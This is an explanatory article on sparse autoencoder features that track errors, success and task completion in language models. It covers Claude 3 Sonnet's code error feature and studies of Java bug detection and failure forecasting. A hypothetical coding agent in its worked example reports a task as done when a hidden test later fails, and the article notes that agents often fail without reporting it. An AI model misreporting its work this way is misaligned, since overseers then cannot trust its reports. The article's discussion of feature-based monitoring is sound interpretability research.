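# Sparse dictionary features for errors, success and task completion in language models and agents

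## What is a sparse dictionary feature, and what could make one an error or success feature?

A sparse dictionary feature is one entry in a long list of patterns that can be added together in the right amounts to rebuild a neural network's internal activity. A computer learns the list from that activity without labels, and a researcher then works out what an entry stands for by looking at the text on which it is active. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, turned to these lists because the individual numbers in a language model's activity rarely correspond to anything a person could name, but the entries often do. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and coding errors in several programming languages in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in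 March 2024.

The coding-error feature suggests that language models might also have features for failure or success in other kinds of tasks. Models now write programs, work through long tasks as agents and control robots, and they often fail without reporting it. With such a feature, a developer could check for failure or success directly instead of relying on the model's account. It's an open question whether these features exist outside code, whether the same feature works across unrelated tasks, and whether changing it changes what the model does.

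### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running activation vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Recording the residual stream halfway up the stack therefore captures the sum of everything the earlier layers added. Templeton and colleagues recorded it there, partly because they expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model.

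Work on features starts from the idea that a concept is a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. An activation that involves several concepts is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the step from concepts to activations has to be linear. The concept itself can be a complicated function of the text, as "this code has a bug" surely is.

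These directions need not line up with single neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared features from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers, and for 82% of the features the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four,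 in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. The network stores the first feature minus the second, and each is on (equal to 1) with probability *p* and otherwise 0. A positive number means the first feature is on, and a negative number means the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel out, which has probability *p*². If each feature is on for one input in a hundred, this happens for one input in ten thousand.

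This readout works because it sets negative values to zero before it outputs each feature. A linear readout of the same number can explain at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. So if a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) scores badly on "the model has made a mistake", the activations may still contain that information.

### The sparse autoencoder

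Nobody knows in advance which directions a trained model uses. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to find them. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a strength for each feature in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its strength there is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of decoder directions $d_i$, plus a constant vector *c*:

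$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a large sample of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term measures how accurately the SAE copies the activation. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total feature strength, which pushes the SAE to use few features for each activation. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

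Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used this design on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). In a JumpReLU SAE (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, *Jumping Ahead*, 2024), each feature has a learned threshold, and any strength below it becomes zero. The penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

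The dictionaries are large but incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained three for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Failing to find an error feature in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

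Templeton and colleagues call the dictionary entries features, while Shi and colleagues call them latents, on the grounds that an SAE returns entries whether or not they match anything the model itself uses.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show every operation that matters. Suppose that the activation is *x* = (3.2, 3.9) and that the dictionary has a feature whose encoder and decoder direction are both (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. There are no offsets, and no other feature is active. The feature's strength is

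$$0.6 \times 3.2 + 0.8 \times 3.9 = 5.04$$

and the rebuilt activation is 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.024, 4.032). The reconstruction error is what the copy leaves out:

$$(3.2,\ 3.9) - (3.024,\ 4.032) = (0.176,\ -0.132)$$

Its length is 0.22, about 4% of the length of *x*.

The L1 penalty has a known defect, called shrinkage, in which training pushes strengths below the values that give the best copy. With the same numbers and *λ* = 1, the loss at strength 5.04 is 0.0484 for the error plus 5.04 for the penalty, or about 5.09. At strength 4.54 the copy is worse, but the total loss falls to about 4.84. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid shrinkage.

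Steering means changing activations while the model runs, either by adding a direction to them or by fixing a feature's strength. Clamping is the version that fixes the strength at a chosen value. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, which amounts to setting the strength to zero. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend a form of edit that leaves the reconstruction error alone. For a single feature, with old strength *s* and new strength *s*′, it is

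$$x' = x + (s' - s)\, d$$

| Operation | New strength | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.04 | (3.2, 3.9) |
| Ablation | 0 | (0.176, −0.132) |
| Clamping to 30 | 30 | (18.176, 23.868) |

Ablation leaves exactly the reconstruction error behind. If the researcher had passed on the SAE's reconstruction instead, the results would have been (0, 0) and (18, 24), and any change in the model's behaviour would have mixed the effect of the edit with the effect of losing the error. The error is tiny in this example, but the difference matters in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the error can hold a third of the variance. Templeton and colleagues kept the error in place when they steered that model.

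The clamped activation is almost six times as long as the original, which is typical. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects usually required strengths outside the range a feature reached on ordinary text. They mostly clamped features at every token to values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect that large values are necessary because steering changes only one feature, whereas several related features would normally be active together. A clamping result is therefore weaker evidence about what a feature does at its usual strength than about what its direction can do at extreme strengths.

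### Six things an error or success feature could track

Researchers name a feature after the text on which it fires, and names like "error" or "failure" are loose enough to cover at least six different things:

1. An error in text that the model reads, such as a bug in a file that somebody else wrote.
2. An error in the model's own output, whether or not anyone has noticed it.
3. An error message that is about to appear. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and it helps to know that a crash report comes next, no matter who caused the crash.
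4. A forecast of failure, meaning an estimate partway through a task that the attempt will not succeed.
5. The outcome, meaning whether the attempt meets the task's success test, regardless of what the agent said or believed.
6. The belief that the task is finished, which an agent needs in some form in order to stop.

Most of these have a counterpart for success, such as correct code in a file, a correct answer, or an "all tests passed" line that is about to appear.

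A short example shows how they differ. A user asks a coding agent to repair a function, `average(scores)`, which should return the mean of a list of scores, or 0 if the list is empty. The file contains the line `return sum(scores) / len(score)`, where `score` should be `scores`. The agent opens the file and then runs the function to reproduce the crash. Its next tool result includes a notice that only two of its twenty steps remain. It corrects the spelling, tests the function on [2, 4], gets 3.0 and reports that the job is done. Afterwards, a hidden test calls the function with an empty list. The function divides by zero, and the attempt fails.

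The table follows the run moment by moment, for a hypothetical agent whose forecasts are sensible but which overlooks the empty list.

| Moment | Error in the text just read | Error in the agent's own output | Error message about to appear | Forecast of failure | Belief that the task is finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file | yes | no | no | low | no |
| Runs the function to reproduce the crash | no | no | yes | low | no |
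| Learns that two steps remain | no | no | no | high | no |
| Writes the repair | no | yes | no | high | no |
| Sees 3.0 and reports success | no | yes | no | low | yes |

No two columns match. A feature that fires only when an error message is imminent would fire when the agent runs the broken function, even though the agent is doing its job well at that point, and would not fire when the agent writes the faulty repair. A feature for the belief that the task is finished would be strongest at the end of a run that failed. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and keep editing code that would already pass every hidden test.

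The outcome is a property of the whole run, and the hidden test that determines it runs after the agent has stopped, so no activation in the trajectory (the full record of the agent's actions and observations) can contain the verdict. A feature can correlate with outcomes only through something present during the run, such as a mistake the model has detected, a prediction of the outcome, or something that merely accompanies failure, like a long transcript. A researcher who looks for features that differ between passing and failing runs could find any of these.

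Templeton and colleagues make a similar distinction for deception. Knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a feature that fires on text about lies may have little to do with whether the model is lying. Similarly, a model trained on millions of bug reports will probably have features for bugs, but those features alone don't show whether it detects its own bugs.

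### Four tests for a feature

Suppose that somebody proposes that a feature means "the model has made a mistake". Four tests bear on the proposal.

*Specificity* is the degree to which a feature fires only when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues use the term this way, and it corresponds to precision in machine learning, which is the share of tokens activating the feature on which the concept is present. (In medical statistics, "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test clears.) For abstract concepts, someone has to judge whether the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations fitted the proposed meaning well, and weak ones fitted it less well. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature seemed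 to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature's measured specificity can therefore depend on how strongly it must fire to count as active.

*Sensitivity* is how consistently a feature fires when the concept is present, which machine-learning researchers call recall. A feature can be specific but not sensitive. Gao and colleagues describe a unit from earlier work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". If it were labelled a "stop" feature, every firing would fit the label, but it would not fire on most uses of the word.

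To measure sensitivity at scale, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected fifteen snippets on which a feature fired, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these made the feature fire. They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 features that looked clearly interpretable, 82 fired on half of the new snippets or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly written snippets don't explain these failures. Human judges who did not know which snippets had failed rated 79% of the failed ones indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the snippets on which the feature fired.

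Those numbers probably overstate how good the features are. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short, which removed almost four fifths of their sample. They also measured each feature against its own examples rather than against a concept, so a feature that fired on every misspelled Python variable name and nothing else could get a perfect score and still miss nearly all errors.

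Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider. Absorption is one known cause of poor sensitivity. The loss penalizes each active feature, so when a dictionary has both a general and a narrow feature for the same thing, training can make the general one inactive wherever the narrow one fires. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that is inactive on algebra. A general error feature could likewise be inactive on division by zero, which would not mean that the model had missed the error.

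Studies often combine specificity and sensitivity into one number, and the choice of measure matters when errors are rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 tokens are errors, a feature that fires on 90% of the errors and 5% of the other tokens fires 585 times, but only 90 of those firings, about 15%, are on errors. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.26. If half of the tokens were errors, the same feature would score 0.92. The AUROC, which is the chance that a feature activates more strongly on a random error than on a random non-error, does not depend on how common errors are, and guessing gives 0.5.

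A feature shows *transfer* if it keeps its meaning in a new domain. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a clear example. It was the most active feature, on average, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Other cases are less clear. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that features that appear to mark a language may instead follow its script, which only a test with the same language in different scripts would reveal.

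In a fair transfer test of a failure feature, researchers choose the feature and its threshold on one kind of task, then apply both unchanged to another. If they instead search for the best feature again on each new task, good scores show only that each task has some feature that helps detect failure, which is a much weaker finding when there are millions of features to choose from.

The *causal effect* test is whether changing the feature changes behaviour in the way its meaning predicts. The other tests cannot settle this because, as Templeton and colleagues note, a feature could respond reliably to something yet have no function. A high strength also does not imply a large effect. When they ablated features one at a time on two short prompts, the correlation between a feature's strength and the effect of removing it was only 0.12.

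A null result from ablation is hard to interpret, because the model may carry the same information by another route, or the dictionary may have split one concept among several features. A positive result can also mislead, as Lamsiyah and colleagues show with a small example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model's activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. Its output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the first number has no effect. A researcher copies A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit looks like a complete success, but it has not changed the third number, which the model actually uses to distinguish A from B. Shi and colleagues accordingly rank a successful intervention fifth on a six-level scale of claims about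 a feature. The top level requires an account that also predicts what happens in cases that were not used to build it.

The effect to look for when editing a feature depends on what the feature supposedly tracks. Weakening a feature for errors in text should make the model continue as if the text were correct. Strengthening a feature for imminent error messages should make the model print one. Strengthening a forecast of failure might make an agent give up or change its plan, and strengthening the belief that the task is finished should make it stop early. A feature for the actual outcome has no direct effect to look for, because the hidden test runs outside the model and an edit can change the test result only by changing what the agent does.

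## What does the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to and cause?

Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract features in code because code allows precise statements about what is correct. For example, a program that uses an undefined variable is wrong, whereas people can disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic. They call the feature they found 1M/1013764 because it is number 1,013,764 in the smallest of their three dictionaries, which has about a million features.

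The dictionaries' training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data and contained none of the conversations between a human and an assistant that Anthropic used later in Sonnet's training. The code prompts also resemble pretraining data. Most are transcripts of terminal sessions, which Sonnet continues by predicting the computer's output.

### What makes the feature fire

The first prompt was an interactive Python session, in which ">>>" marks a line that the user types. The user defines a function for adding two numbers, misspells a variable and calls the function:

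```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onward. It also fired on similar bugs in C and in Scheme, which looks very different from Python. Some Python syntax features, by contrast, fired on Java but not on more distant languages such as Haskell. The code error feature was the only concrete example Templeton and colleagues had found of an abstract feature spanning many languages.

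All three programs contained the same misspelling, so a feature for typos would have produced the same results. Templeton and colleagues therefore put "rihgt" into a set of walking directions in English, and the feature did not activate. It did activate on code without typos, such as `1 / 0` and a function call to print a message −1 times. In public web text and code, they found that it also activated on array overflows, assertions of false statements such as `1==2`, strings passed where a function needed an integer, writes to a null pointer (an address that points to nothing) and programs that exited with a nonzero error code.

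The nonzero exit code differs somewhat from the other items, because it signals that a program failed, and a correct program will return one if, say, its input file is missing. So the feature seems to cover some signs of failure as well as mistakes in code. It is unknown whether this extends to failures outside code, because the only prompt outside code, the walking directions, contained a typo rather than a failure. Templeton and colleagues found that a related feature for insecure code also fired on pictures of people bypassing security measures, but they report nothing similar for the code error feature.

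Templeton and colleagues also don't claim that the feature covers every error in code, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of error. The feature may be broad partly because of the dictionary's size. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, and the code error feature could split similarly into features for undefined names, bad arithmetic and so on. They don't report what happened to it in the larger dictionaries.

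A larger dictionary might not contain a counterpart to the code error feature. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert_AIZI (2024) compared features from the smallest and largest dictionaries in Anthropic's supplementary list of safety-related features. Only seven of the 22 features from the smallest dictionary had a counterpart from the largest. The list includes only selected features, so this probably understates how many recur.

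### What happens when the feature is clamped

To find out what the feature does, Templeton and colleagues clamped it on three prompts.

They began with a correct version of the `add` function and clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum, the highest strength it had reached on the dictionary's training text. Sonnet should have printed 3, but it printed a traceback, which is Python's report of where a program crashed. The traceback ended with an error message that "+" does not work on two integers, although adding integers is a basic use of "+". It also located the crash in a file called `add.py`, which did not appear in the session.

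Next they clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum on the version with the misspelling. Without the clamp, Sonnet correctly predicted an error message for the undefined name `rihgt`. With it, Sonnet printed 3, the result the function would have returned if the user had spelled the variable properly.

The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet needs this feature to notice the bug. The encoder never produces a negative strength, so a negative clamp both switches the feature off and subtracts its direction from the activation. If the feature would normally have been at its maximum, clamping it to −5 times the maximum lowers its strength by six times the maximum. The first sixth of that change removes the feature, and the rest pushes the activation to a place it would never reach through this feature. Setting the strength to zero would have been the right test of whether Sonnet relies on the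 feature, but Templeton and colleagues report no such test for it.

Scaling Monosemanticity does report evidence about the effect of a neighbouring feature, 1M/697189, at its normal strength. This feature fires on functions that perform addition, including those that add only by calling another function that does. When Sonnet had to work out the result of code with an addition function, the feature was among the ten with the highest attribution, an estimate of how much switching a feature off would change the next token. The addition feature therefore appears to matter at its normal strength, and the code error feature may too.

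In the last intervention, Templeton and colleagues added one more ">>>" to the end of the buggy prompt, as if the user were about to type again, and clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum. Sonnet rewrote the whole function with the correct spelling and then called it again. The researchers found this surprising. They call the result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt, but they think the fact that it happened at all points to a deep connection between the feature and Sonnet's understanding of bugs.

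If Sonnet had detected nothing wrong with the code, there would have been no reason for it to rewrite the code. Perhaps the clamp made Sonnet write error-free text, so the code that came next was correct. A simpler possibility is that Sonnet would have retyped the function even without the clamp, as people often do when a function fails. Templeton and colleagues don't show what Sonnet wrote after the same prompt when the feature wasn't clamped.

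Each of these results comes from a single published prompt. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) complained that Anthropic's paper relied on cherry-picked demonstrations and didn't show that its features could compete with other ways of changing a model. Casper wanted researchers to choose a set of edits in advance and then test whether features could produce them.

Templeton and colleagues compared steering with features to a simpler method for seven concepts, including code errors. For each concept, they averaged the activations on one or two examples with the concept and one or two without it, then steered with the difference, tuning the strength by hand. For code errors and four other concepts, the feature changed Sonnet's output usefully and the difference vector did not. For the remaining two, both methods worked about equally well. This is some evidence that the dictionary found a better direction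 for code errors than a crude comparison of buggy and correct code would have. But the simpler method had very few examples to work with, and Templeton and colleagues accept that other methods might do as well or better with more.

### A bug, or an error message on its way?

In a terminal transcript, an error message usually follows a bug. A feature that represents "this code is wrong" would therefore fire in mostly the same places as one that represents "an error message is coming", and most of the experiments are consistent with either interpretation.

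The feature doesn't activate on a typo in English prose, which shows only that it isn't a general typo detector. It could still be responding to the likelihood of an error message rather than to the bug itself. The Python and Scheme prompts end with a call to the broken function, and the C prompt ends with a command to compile the broken program, so an error message should come next in all three. The English prompt, which contains walking directions, ends where an assistant is about to reply, so no error message is expected.

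The feature fires on a misspelled name inside a Python function, before any error message is due. Python doesn't look up names inside a function until the function is called. This is evidence against the idea that the feature predicts only the next token, but it could still be predicting an error message a few lines later.

The request to print a message −1 times is a better case, because it doesn't raise an error in Python. The function loops over `range(-1)`, which is empty, so it prints nothing and finishes normally. A feature that accurately predicted error messages would not have activated here. However, Sonnet may have wrongly expected a message, and Templeton and colleagues don't show how it continued.

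Clamping the feature made Sonnet print an error message, but this may not show whether the feature detects bugs or promotes error messages. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which directly promote certain words. In a Gemma 2 model, heavily amplifying an input feature that fires on the word "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". Amplifying an output feature for hair made the model write "hair". By the same logic, amplifying an input feature for bugs should make Sonnet write a traceback, as if it had just read a bug, and amplifying an output feature for error messages should produce a traceback too.

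The negative clamp on the buggy function doesn't separate the two readings either, because a model that missed the bug and one that merely can't print an error would both naturally print 3. The rewritten function could have separated them. After ">>>" it's the user's turn to type, so no error message is due, and suppressing a feature for imminent error messages should have had little effect. However, this is the experiment without a published control.

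The evidence leans towards the feature representing "something is wrong with this code", mainly because of the timing and the call that doesn't crash. Two more prompts would have made the case much stronger by separating bugs from error messages. One is a buggy source file that nobody runs, so there is no error message. The other is a correct program that deliberately raises an error when it gets bad input.

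The feature might also be an intermediate step in turning a detected bug into an expected error message, and one might find such a step in the middle layer. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and scored each as an input feature and as an output feature. Features in the first half of the model tended to be input features, features in the last third tended to be output features, and those between scored low on both. But the scores depend on lists of individual tokens, so a feature for something as abstract as a bug could score low whatever its role.

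*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes another role such a feature could play. Transformers use attention to move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feature can change which earlier tokens the model attends to without promoting any particular word. For instance, the code error feature could mark the definition of `add` as broken, so that Sonnet retrieves this information when it reaches the call.

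Liu and Deng argue that one can't determine what a feature does from the texts on which it fires, and propose reading its role from the model's weights. They compute which tokens match the feature's encoder direction, which tokens its decoder direction promotes, and how the decoder direction affects attention in the next layer. They then check the prediction by setting the feature to zero. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, by thresholds Liu and Deng chose. In every layer they tested in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing one of these features changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did in at least 88% of pairs. The same analysis would show whether 1M/1013764 promotes words like "Traceback", but it requires the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic keeps private.

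### Does the name fit when the feature is weak?

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, which are a small and unusual share of all the texts that activate it. This was Robert_AIZI's main objection to Anthropic's paper. In the paper's ratings of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the typical activation was on text unrelated to the bridge. The name fit only very strong activations, which Robert_AIZI estimated from the graph to be less than 10% of the total.

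Robert_AIZI then applied the point to a developer who shuts down an AI system whenever its code error feature fires too much. The feature also fires on many things that are not code errors, so the developer would get constant false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss real errors. The post gives no counts for this feature, which was not among the four that Claude 3 Opus rated. The argument is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, since all four rated features fitted their labels less well when they fired weakly.

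Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for weak activations, and for an error alarm it matters a lot which is right:

- Strength may represent confidence. Weak firing on correct code would then be a mild suspicion, and the threshold would set how sure the model must be before the alarm goes off.
- The feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related things, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to do. Weak firing might then mean unusual code, or a discussion of debugging.
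- The dictionary may have separated the features badly, or features with overlapping directions may interfere with each other. In either case weak firing is partly noise.
- The label may be slightly wrong, and the weak activations may be where this shows.

They don't think very weak activations mean much, and they have found that rounding them down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They add that the largest activations affect behaviour most. A commenter on Robert_AIZI's post made the same point and suggested weighting each activation by its strength when judging a label. The commenter also warned that the model might use the weak activations for other computations, in which case removing the feature would damage unrelated abilities.

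The worry about relying on strongest examples predates sparse autoencoders. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The sentences that activated one neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs when drawn from a set of Quora questions, but were about historical events and began with dates when drawn from Wikipedia. Across four collections of text, the neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions also looked meaningful, as annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of their sets of top sentences, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random.

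Casper criticized Anthropic's paper for not mentioning this work. The code error feature is less exposed to the problem than most features, because Templeton and colleagues tested it on prompts they wrote themselves, in three languages, and not just on its top examples. But they chose nearly all of those prompts to contain errors. A fair check would also measure how often the feature fires on a large body of correct code from several sources.

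The opposite failure, in which the feature stays silent or nearly silent on real errors, is harder to measure. Templeton and colleagues say that it's difficult to generate examples of a concept without bias, and that a feature may stand for something narrower than its label suggests. A commenter on Casper's post found a hint of this problem in another feature, labeled as representing AI as a threat to humanity. Some of the texts that activated it most weakly were plainly about machines destroying human technology, so a threshold high enough to exclude irrelevant text would also have excluded them. Later measurements by Tian and colleagues cover only open models, and there is no published figure for how many code errors 1M/1013764 misses.

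## Can sparse features tell correct code from buggy code?

Templeton and colleagues gave no counts of hits and false alarms for Claude 3 Sonnet's code error feature. Two studies from 2025 report them for features in small open models with publicly downloadable dictionaries. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, tried to tell buggy Java functions from repaired ones by the features that fired while a model read them. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that predict whether a model's own Python solution will pass its tests, before the model writes any of it. Both studies report high scores for detecting errors, but much of those scores comes from how common errors were in the test data.

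### Buggy and patched Java functions

Melo and colleagues used pairs containing the same function with and without a bug. They took 488 pairs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in 17 open-source Java projects, and 90 from GitBug-Java, which draws on changes that programmers made to 55 projects in 2023. They took another 162 from a Java version of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with bugs inserted by researchers. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

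The models were GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features per layer, and Gemma 2B, with 16,384. To choose features, Melo and colleagues computed how much each feature's strength $f_j$ differed, on average, between the two members of a training pair:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| f_j(\text{buggy}_i) - f_j(\text{patched}_i) \right|$$

They trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on the *k* features with the largest differences. They did not train the language models any further.

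The absolute value bars discard the sign of the difference. Suppose that one feature is stronger by 1 in every buggy function, and another is stronger by 3 in half of the buggy functions and weaker by 3 in the other half. The second gets the higher score, although on average it doesn't distinguish buggy functions from correct ones. The rule therefore finds features that respond to edits, and the random forest is then used to determine whether any of them respond to bugs.

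The best result was an F1 score of 0.89, from Gemma 2B on GitBug-Java. GPT-2 Small reached 0.76 on Defects4J, and Gemma 2B reached 0.67 on HumanEval. The SAE features generally did better than classifiers that used only word counts, and better than three language models that Melo and colleagues trained for the task (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT).

Since half of the functions are buggy, a classifier that labels every function buggy has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67, the same F1 score as the HumanEval result. A classifier that correctly labels two thirds of the buggy functions and two thirds of the patched ones would also score 0.67, so the F1 score doesn't distinguish a useful classifier from a constant answer here. Melo and colleagues report that accuracy was also higher than that of the trained models, which suggests that the features carry some information.

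The 0.89 is well above 0.67, but it comes from only 18 pairs (a fifth of the 90), or 36 functions, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. Melo and colleagues also tried every layer and several values of *k*, and they describe no separate data for choosing among them. If they picked the best combination by its test score, some of the 0.89 is luck.

The transfer test measured the relative change in F1 when a classifier trained on one dataset was applied unchanged to another. Gemma 2B's features transferred fairly consistently, while GPT-2 Small's lost more F1 when the target was HumanEval. In most other combinations, the SAE features transferred about as well as the trained models, and from HumanEval to GitBug-Java they transferred better than those models.

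However, a small drop on this measure is weak evidence of transfer. All three datasets are balanced, so a classifier that always answers "buggy" scores 0.67 on each and appears to transfer perfectly. If a classifier scored 0.89 on GitBug-Java and always answered "buggy" on the other two datasets, its score would drop by only 25%. All the data is also Java, so the results don't show whether the features work in other languages.

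### What a signal in the first layer suggests

Melo and colleagues looked most closely at Gemma 2B's first layer (layer 0). They found that a few features there accounted for most of the classifier's decisions, and concluded that the model's early layers hold useful information about code.

Layer 0 features are unlikely to detect bugs as such. The dictionary reads the residual stream after a single layer, when information has moved from earlier tokens to later ones only once. In one of the study's examples, a function that builds a database address adds a slash before checking whether there is a database name to put after it, so an address without a name ends in a stray slash. The repaired version adds the slash after the check. To detect this bug, a model must determine what the function returns when the name is missing and whether that is a valid address, which probably takes several layers.

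The classifier can work even if the model doesn't represent bugs, as long as repairs change the code's text in recognizable ways. For instance, many repairs add a check for a missing value. A feature that fires on such checks would help to identify patched functions even if the model didn't represent what was wrong with the originals. The features that Melo and colleagues illustrate could work this way. One from GPT-2 Small activates strongly where the database function joins pieces of text, but the repaired version does this too. One from Gemma 2B's layer 0 activates strongly on conditional logic, which is also common in correct code.

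*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), which analyzes the circuits a language model uses to detect security flaws, also finds most of the activity in the early layers. It reports 414 active nodes in layer 0 and 19 in layer 25, and describes the early layers' processing as lexical parsing.

Classifiers that used word counts did worse than the SAE features, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The features must contain some information that word counts lack, but it could still be quite shallow, such as which symbols are next to each other, because one layer of attention is enough to combine neighbouring tokens.

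Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their features may reflect "token statistics". They cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produce features that score about as well on automatic interpretability tests as those from trained models. Repeating Melo and colleagues' study with an untrained GPT-2 would show how much of the score depends on what the model learned in training.

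### Forecasting failure before the code exists

Tahimic and Cheng gave the base version of Gemma-2-2b problems from MBPP, a set of about a thousand basic Python exercises. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and the line "# Solution:". The model wrote its solution at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely next token. A solution counted as correct if it passed all three tests.

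They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. Every prompt ends with the same words, so any difference in activations between problems must come from the description and tests earlier in the prompt. That difference could still reflect something simple, such as the length of the problem.

They used half of the problems to choose features from all 26 layers, after excluding those that fired on more than 2% of a sample of general text. For forecasting failure, they ranked features by a t-statistic, which compares the average strength on failed and solved problems with the spread of the strengths:

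$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{failed}} - \mu_{\text{solved}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{failed}}^2 / N_{\text{failed}} + \sigma_{\text{solved}}^2 / N_{\text{solved}}}}$$

Swapping the two groups in the same formula ranks features for forecasting success. For steering, they used a separation score, which is the share of solved problems on which a feature fires minus the share of failed problems on which it fires, or the reverse.

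| Purpose | Layer | Feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast failure | 19 | 5441 | *t* = 5.680 |
| Forecast success | 16 | 14439 | *t* = 5.086 |
| Steer towards correct code | 16 | 11225 | separation 0.221 |
| Steer towards incorrect code | 25 | 2853 | separation 0.201 |

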